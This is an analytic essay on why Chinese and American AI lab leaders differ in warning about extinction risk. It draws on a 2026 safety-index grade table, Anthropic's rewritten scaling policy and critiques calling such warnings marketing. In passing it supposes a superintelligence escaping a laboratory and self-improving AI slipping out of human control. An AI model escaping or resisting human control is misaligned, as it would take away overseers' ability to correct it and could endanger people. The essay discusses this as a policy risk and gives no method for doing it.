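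Chief executives who think their labs are behind may see the danger as a problem for the labs that are ahead. An American chief executive who warns about superintelligence is talking about something he expects his own company to build, while a Chinese one may expect someone else to build it first. He may therefore feel less responsible, but he has little reason to feel safe, because a superintelligence that escaped from a laboratory in California could also kill people in Beijing.

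Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, writes in DigiChina's forum that when Chinese models lagged, Chinese officials treated the safety of general-purpose models as a distant concern and saw existential risk as somewhat less imminent than some Western researchers did. She thinks they have paid more attention as Chinese models have approached the frontier, although she leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic. If company heads are changing their minds for the same reason, they should warn more often from 2026 onwards. Tang's shift from saying nothing about danger in January to warning about oversight late in the year fits this explanation. Zhang Peng's signatures also fit if he thinks superintelligence is dangerous but distant.

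This explanation fits Eddie Wu badly, because he called AGI inevitable and predicted that self-improving superintelligence would follow. He could believe that superintelligence will be harmless, but then it is odd that neither he nor any of the other Chinese lab leaders has publicly argued against people who think it is dangerous, as Mensch does. AI Impacts' survey also did not find less worry among researchers who had studied in Asia.

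Another survey could test this fairly well by anonymously asking senior staff at Chinese and American labs the same question about extinction. If the two groups gave similar answers, different beliefs could not explain much of the gap in public statements. If the Chinese estimates were much lower, there would be less need for political explanations.

### Weak rewards for warning

The heads of American AI companies can benefit from warning about the danger. A reputation for taking it seriously helps with recruitment, as it did with Jacob Coxon at Anthropic, and can give a company influence over new laws. In 2023, when senators were looking for guidance on AI, Sam Altman urged them to introduce federal licensing. By 2025, when Washington was much less interested in regulation, he told lawmakers that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. He may have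 changed his mind on the merits, but he also clearly had less to gain from sounding worried.

A Chinese founder who warned about extinction could expect less support than an American one. Wang cites a KPMG survey in which 69% of respondents in China said that AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% in the United States. She cautions against taking this approval at face value in a country that censors criticism, but the Chinese public still seems mostly to like AI. Wang also describes how the state has dismantled independent campaign groups of the kind that would applaud and repeat such a warning in America.

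Some people in China also see Western warnings as a way of competing. Dong (2025) argues in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* that countries and companies now compete over how to define AI risk. In Dong's analysis, talk of existential risk from frontier models draws attention to Silicon Valley and makes American companies seem both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it. A Chinese founder who agrees might feel that warning about extinction would advertise his American rivals.

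Dong, a scholar at Tsinghua, recommends technical safeguards however people define the risk, so the essay does not dismiss the danger. It also applies the same analysis to Europe and China, and describes China's own slogan, that AI safety is a global public good, as a challenge to Western dominance.

Suspicion of the warnings is common in the West too. Mensch thinks large companies use exaggerated fears to lobby for rules that would shut out smaller competitors. Hashim, in *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up*, complains that Amodei's policy proposals are so timid that people can easily dismiss him as "just another tech CEO crying wolf" to influence regulation. Hashim adds that this could be a fatal mistake if Amodei is right. A company can profit from a true warning, so proof of a commercial motive wouldn't show that the danger is small.

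Weak rewards explain Wu's cheerful speech to cloud customers better than they explain the signatures of Zhipu's leaders, since the heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba had similar incentives. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* suggests that some experts in China may comment on safety partly for the reward of joining an international class of far-sighted technologists. Tang might value that as a professor, and Yang was speaking to specialists who might have admired it.

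Comparing what the same leader says at home and abroad would help show whether rewards or political constraint explain the silence. Western journalists and safety-minded customers give more credit for warnings, so a leader who responds to rewards should sound more worried when speaking to them, while one who fears the government should be more careful with foreigners. Zhang Peng did not mention any danger when he spoke to a foreign news agency in September 2025, but he signed an American campaign group's statement three weeks later.

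## Whether the statements match what the companies do

A leader's warnings are a poor guide to how carefully the company behaves. The three companies whose heads signed the 2023 extinction statement score highest in the AI Safety Index, but their scores are still low, and Elon Musk's company gets a failing grade despite his warnings. In China, Zhipu's chief executive has signed two texts about extreme danger, yet Zhipu scores almost exactly the same as Alibaba, whose leaders rarely mention such dangers.

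### The Summer 2026 grades

The Summer 2026 edition of the Index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. Staff at the Future of Life Institute collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Zhipu answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew best, and the institute averaged their grades. The experts included Stuart Russell, Zeng Yi and David Krueger. Krueger suggested the one-sentence format of the 2023 statement.

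| Company | What its head has said about extinction | Overall | Existential safety | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei signed in 2023 and gives percentages for a vaguer disaster | C+ (2.66) | D+ | B- |
| OpenAI | Altman signed in 2023 and gave blunt early warnings | C (2.28) | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Hassabis signed in 2023 | C (2.01) | D | C |
| Meta | Zuckerberg plays the danger down | D+ (1.32) | F | D- |
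| Zhipu | Zhang Peng signed two joint texts | D- (0.88) | F | C- |
| Alibaba's cloud business | Nothing known from Wu | D- (0.87) | F | C- |
| xAI | Musk has put annihilation at 20% | F (0.65) | F | F |
| DeepSeek | Nothing known from Liang | F (0.47) | F | D- |
| Mistral | Mensch dismisses the danger | F (0.33) | F | F |

The existential safety grade is the most relevant to extinction. It covers a company's strategy for extreme risks, its monitoring of its own models, its safety research and its support for outside researchers. The institute's summary gives C- as the ceiling for this grade, but no company on the scorecard got above D+. All three Chinese companies got an F, as did Meta, xAI and Mistral.

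Musk is the clearest case of a leader whose words don't match his company's conduct. He has put the chance of annihilation at 20%, but the institute found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. xAI's grades are no higher than Meta's in any of the six domains, although Mark Zuckerberg has never given warnings like Musk's.

The grades depend partly on what companies say, so they aren't a fully independent check on those statements. One domain covers information sharing, and two of its ten indicators are whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed the Superintelligence Statement, which the institute organised. Leaving this domain out of the averages doesn't change the order of the companies, except that Zhipu and Alibaba, already nearly tied, become too close to rank.

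But disclosure also matters in the other domains. For existential safety, the reviewers look for published strategies and research, so a company that did excellent work in secret could still fail. The institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell a company with poor safety practices from one that discloses little about them.

The current harms grade depends more on how models perform in outside tests, and there Zhipu and Alibaba beat Meta and xAI. This suggests that some of the Chinese companies' low marks elsewhere reflect secrecy more than carelessness. The result doesn't show that these companies are ready for superintelligence, because the tests mostly concern problems like harmful answers and weak privacy.

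The reviewers mainly criticize the Chinese companies for leaving extreme risks to the government, which the Future of Life Institute describes as "complete passivity". The criticism is fair if the government's rules don't cover those risks. But a company can't rewrite a binding rule when it becomes inconvenient, as it can with its own policy.

### Zhipu and the Seoul commitments

Zhipu promised to publish a safety framework when it signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024. Two years later it had not published one, according to the Future of Life Institute. Alibaba and DeepSeek, which are not listed as signers, had not published one either, so the promise made no visible difference.

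All five American companies signed and have published frameworks. This is one of the few promises that companies in both countries made and that outsiders can easily check. The American companies have kept it better than the Chinese ones, though laws in California and the European Union also require such documents. The reviewers found that the frameworks often lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who can stop a release.

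Zhipu was the only Chinese company to answer the institute's survey, and the reviewers considered it more open than Alibaba and DeepSeek. Zhang Peng, who signed extinction-risk statements, therefore leads a company that is slightly more open but has no better grade for existential safety. Moonshot has no grade to compare with Yang Zhilin's remark about a threat to humanity.

### Anthropic's dropped pause commitment

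Anthropic gets the best overall grade, but it has withdrawn its best-known promise. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, the first framework of its kind, required stricter safeguards once a model reached certain capabilities, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. If Anthropic couldn't introduce the safeguards in time, it would pause development and release.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed the promise to pause. A month earlier, Dario Amodei had written that the world was considerably closer to real danger than it had been in 2023.

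Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Whatever its rivals do, Anthropic will keep its existing safeguards and publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It still promises to delay if it has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or if every competitor at the frontier can make such a case and Anthropic's own safeguards are weaker than theirs. Neither situation is likely in a close race, and Anthropic decides whether they apply.

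Anthropic's main reason is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the company that stopped can no longer do safety research at the frontier. In a post about the change, Anthropic (2026) gave two further reasons: its tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and the American government had been slow to act in a political climate hostile to regulation.

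Every company can use the main reason for not stopping, and if they all do, none will stop. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, which gives companies a reason to loosen their commitments further.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, suggest that a pause by Anthropic would also be a credible sign that the company thinks the risks are serious, and could push others to act. The disagreement is therefore about how rivals and governments would react, which nobody knows. A lone pause would achieve little if they carried on as before, but it could achieve a great deal if the shock led to binding rules.

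The old promise was also weaker than it looked. The first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its safeguards only in an extreme emergency, but from the second version, a footnote also let it do so if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund criticise Anthropic for letting people believe that the promise was binding. They were initially rather negative about the rewrite but became more positive, because they think an honest policy is better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. The old rules had also given Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. Williams and Freund still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks.

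Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, is harsher. In the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she says Anthropic is dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. She thinks its policy had always paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to the harm its chatbot can do now.

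Removing the promise doesn't show that Amodei is insincere. A leader who thinks AI could kill everyone and that his rivals are less careful has a reason to keep developing it, as does one who only wants to make money. They should differ more over binding rules for all companies, since the leader who fears extinction would want them, while the one who only wants money would want them only if they favoured him. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped similar pledges.

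### Pauses that depend on everyone else

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, within days of each other, and Demis Hassabis said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that these endorsements depend on several well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time, on identical terms that others could verify. None of the companies offered to go first, and the proposals don't define what would start or end a pause, or who would decide.

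A conditional offer can still be worth making, since countries usually agree to give up weapons only if others do the same. But the offer doesn't require the leader to do anything until the others accept, so a better test of sincerity is whether the leader works to get them to accept.

The American evidence is mixed. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* reports that in July 2026 Sam Altman said OpenAI researchers had helped shape the employees' letter on pacing AI, and that he had talked with the White House about building the tools to do it. Hassabis proposed a federally overseen body to test models before release. Amodei called for mandatory safety testing, but also for tighter controls on the chips and techniques that help China develop powerful models. Such controls could give Washington something to bargain with, or make Beijing less willing to agree to a joint pause.

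In October someone leaked a draft AI safety bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. Anthony Cimino, who runs the company's federal affairs team, said the draft didn't include everything Anthropic wanted. He said some ideas, such as those in Amodei's September essay on pacing, were so new that the company was still working out whether they could become law.

Mowshowitz replies in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) that people who circulate a bill are showing what they are asking for. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he adds that the bill was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Cimino's explanation is believable for an essay only a few weeks old, but less convincing for the company's wider demands, since Anthropic had argued for rewriting its own policy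 on the grounds that only collective action would work.

Because these conditions depend partly on China, the silence of some Chinese lab leaders has practical consequences. Zhang Peng has endorsed a prohibition that would bind everyone, which is roughly what the American heads say they would accept. If Liang Wenfeng and Eddie Wu did the same, American companies would find it harder to assume that China would refuse. But Liang's and Wu's support wouldn't be enough, because only the two governments could agree on checks and enforce them.

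### The November 2026 statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, shortly before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, the Center for AI Safety released *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Amodei had signed the center's extinction statement three and a half years earlier. The new statement accuses the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. It also accuses Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its pledges and lobbying for rules that served its own interests.

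The signers otherwise disagree widely. They include Geoffrey Irving, who thinks extinction is a serious danger, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. The psychologist Steven Pinker and the economics Nobel laureate Oliver Hart also signed. The statement doesn't mention extinction, so signing it is not evidence of any particular view on that risk.

Krueger also signed, a few months after serving on the Index's panel, as did the Future of Life Institute's chair and its president. This is consistent with Anthropic having the highest grade in the Index, because the most careful of nine companies may still not be careful enough, and its grade for existential safety was only a D+.

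Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the organisers accuse Anthropic of presenting self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, dropping its unilateral commitments to pause, and lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

Anthropic had answered much of this before the statement appeared. It had said that pausing alone could make the world less safe, and Cimino had defended its draft bill. Amodei answers the charge of racing with the idea of a "race to the top", in which a careful company at the front pushes its rivals to raise their standards. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei gave examples in October, saying that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model for four months and had turned away companies under Chinese control.

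A four-month delay costs money, so it is better evidence of caution than a speech. But the delay was over a model's dangerous hacking abilities, which fall short of a threat of extinction. There is also some evidence for the race to the top, since Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that adopted frameworks after Anthropic did. But they worry that other companies could now use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

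### Whether extinction talk is marketing

If warnings don't reliably go with careful conduct, company leaders may have another reason for making them, as critics have argued since before the 2023 statement. In March 2023 the columnist Brian Merchant argued that "apocalyptic doomsaying" about AI helped Altman market his products. The Los Angeles Times article *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) quotes him and the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz, who suspected the warnings were linked to executives' calls for regulation. Facebook and other social media companies had earlier asked for rules and then had a say when lawmakers wrote them.

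Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023) quotes the writer Robert Bateman, who noted that Altman had talked of leaving the European market over proposed rules on disclosing training data, and advised readers not to take the warnings seriously. In the same article, the philosopher Émile Torres complained that the signers would never put their names to a similar document about the harm their companies were already causing.

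The charge later spread to the political right. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, responded to an essay by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark by accusing the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* reports. Regulatory capture means getting rules written to suit the company they are supposed to restrain. In September 2026, some people dismissed Evan Hubinger's post about extinction as an advertisement for Anthropic ahead of its share sale.

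In October 2025, Amodei defended the company in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025), presenting "speaking honestly about risks and benefits" as part of its purpose. He would say this whether or not Sacks was right, so the behaviour of other companies and the dates of the warnings are more useful for answering Sacks.

Most heads of the largest technology companies play down the danger of extinction from AI. If talking about it were good marketing, more companies would do so. Mark Zuckerberg called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid in 2016, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon called it overhyped in 2018. In 2023, Jensen Huang of Nvidia told a journalist who was worried about humanity becoming obsolete that AI was no different from how microwaves work. Nvidia has probably gained more from the AI boom than any other company,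 and it did so without warning its customers about extinction.

This is good evidence against the idea that the whole industry is spreading fear to sell products, but weaker evidence about Anthropic or OpenAI. A start-up that needs to attract idealistic researchers, or to stand out from much richer companies, may benefit from a warning that would only cause trouble for Amazon.

Several leaders also voiced the fear long before they had anything to sell. Shane Legg gave his estimate when DeepMind was a tiny research company, and Altman warned about superhuman AI months before he co-founded OpenAI. Axios similarly points out that others in the field had expressed Hubinger's view for years before Anthropic planned to sell shares.

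The dates make it hard to believe that these people invented the danger to promote a chatbot. They don't rule out mixed motives, because even a laboratory without products needs donors and staff, and a sincere fear can become useful later. Altman grew more cheerful as OpenAI grew, which would be strange if fear sold the product. Shortly before the board briefly removed him in November 2023, he said he didn't think everyone was going to go extinct.

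Warnings can also hurt the company that makes them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that Anthropic told investors its views on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Companies list even unlikely risks in such filings, so the sentence alone is weak evidence, but Sacks's attack shows that the backlash was real.

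A company can benefit from reassuring people about AI as much as from warning them. In the July 2026 debate that Axios describes, Huang, who sells chips to everyone, argued for open models, and Zuckerberg argued for giving everyone access to powerful AI. Amodei, who sells closed models, wanted testing and controls that would hold back some of his competitors. A commercial motive is therefore as much a reason to ignore Huang as to ignore Amodei.

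Krueger welcomes the companies' gestures towards a coordinated slowdown but says in the institute's summary that chief executives are "still not telling people how urgent the risk is". This is almost the opposite of the charge that the warnings are marketing. If he is right, the leaders' public warnings are milder than what they believe. Samuel Marks and Jacob Coxon said the same of Anthropic and OpenAI that September.

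### What Chinese silence adds

Chinese companies also need customers, staff and investors, and they have attracted them without talking about extinction. Alibaba's share price jumped after Eddie Wu promised superintelligence and mentioned no danger. Executives can evidently make their technology sound immensely powerful without saying it could kill everyone. This counts against the simplest version of the claim that extinction warnings are marketing, which is that American leaders need fear to create excitement.

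Chinese companies' silence about extinction risk has little bearing on the charge that American companies warn of it to achieve regulatory capture. American companies can hope to shape new laws by testifying to Congress and appealing to the public. Chinese companies influence rules mainly by helping officials draft standards, and public warnings would add little to that influence, so they would be expected to stay silent whether the American warnings are sincere or a lobbying tactic.

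A Chinese company's silence doesn't show whether it is careless or privately careful, and the Index can't distinguish the two when a company publishes so little. Better evidence would be a published framework from Zhipu, or DeepSeek or Alibaba delaying a model because of test results.
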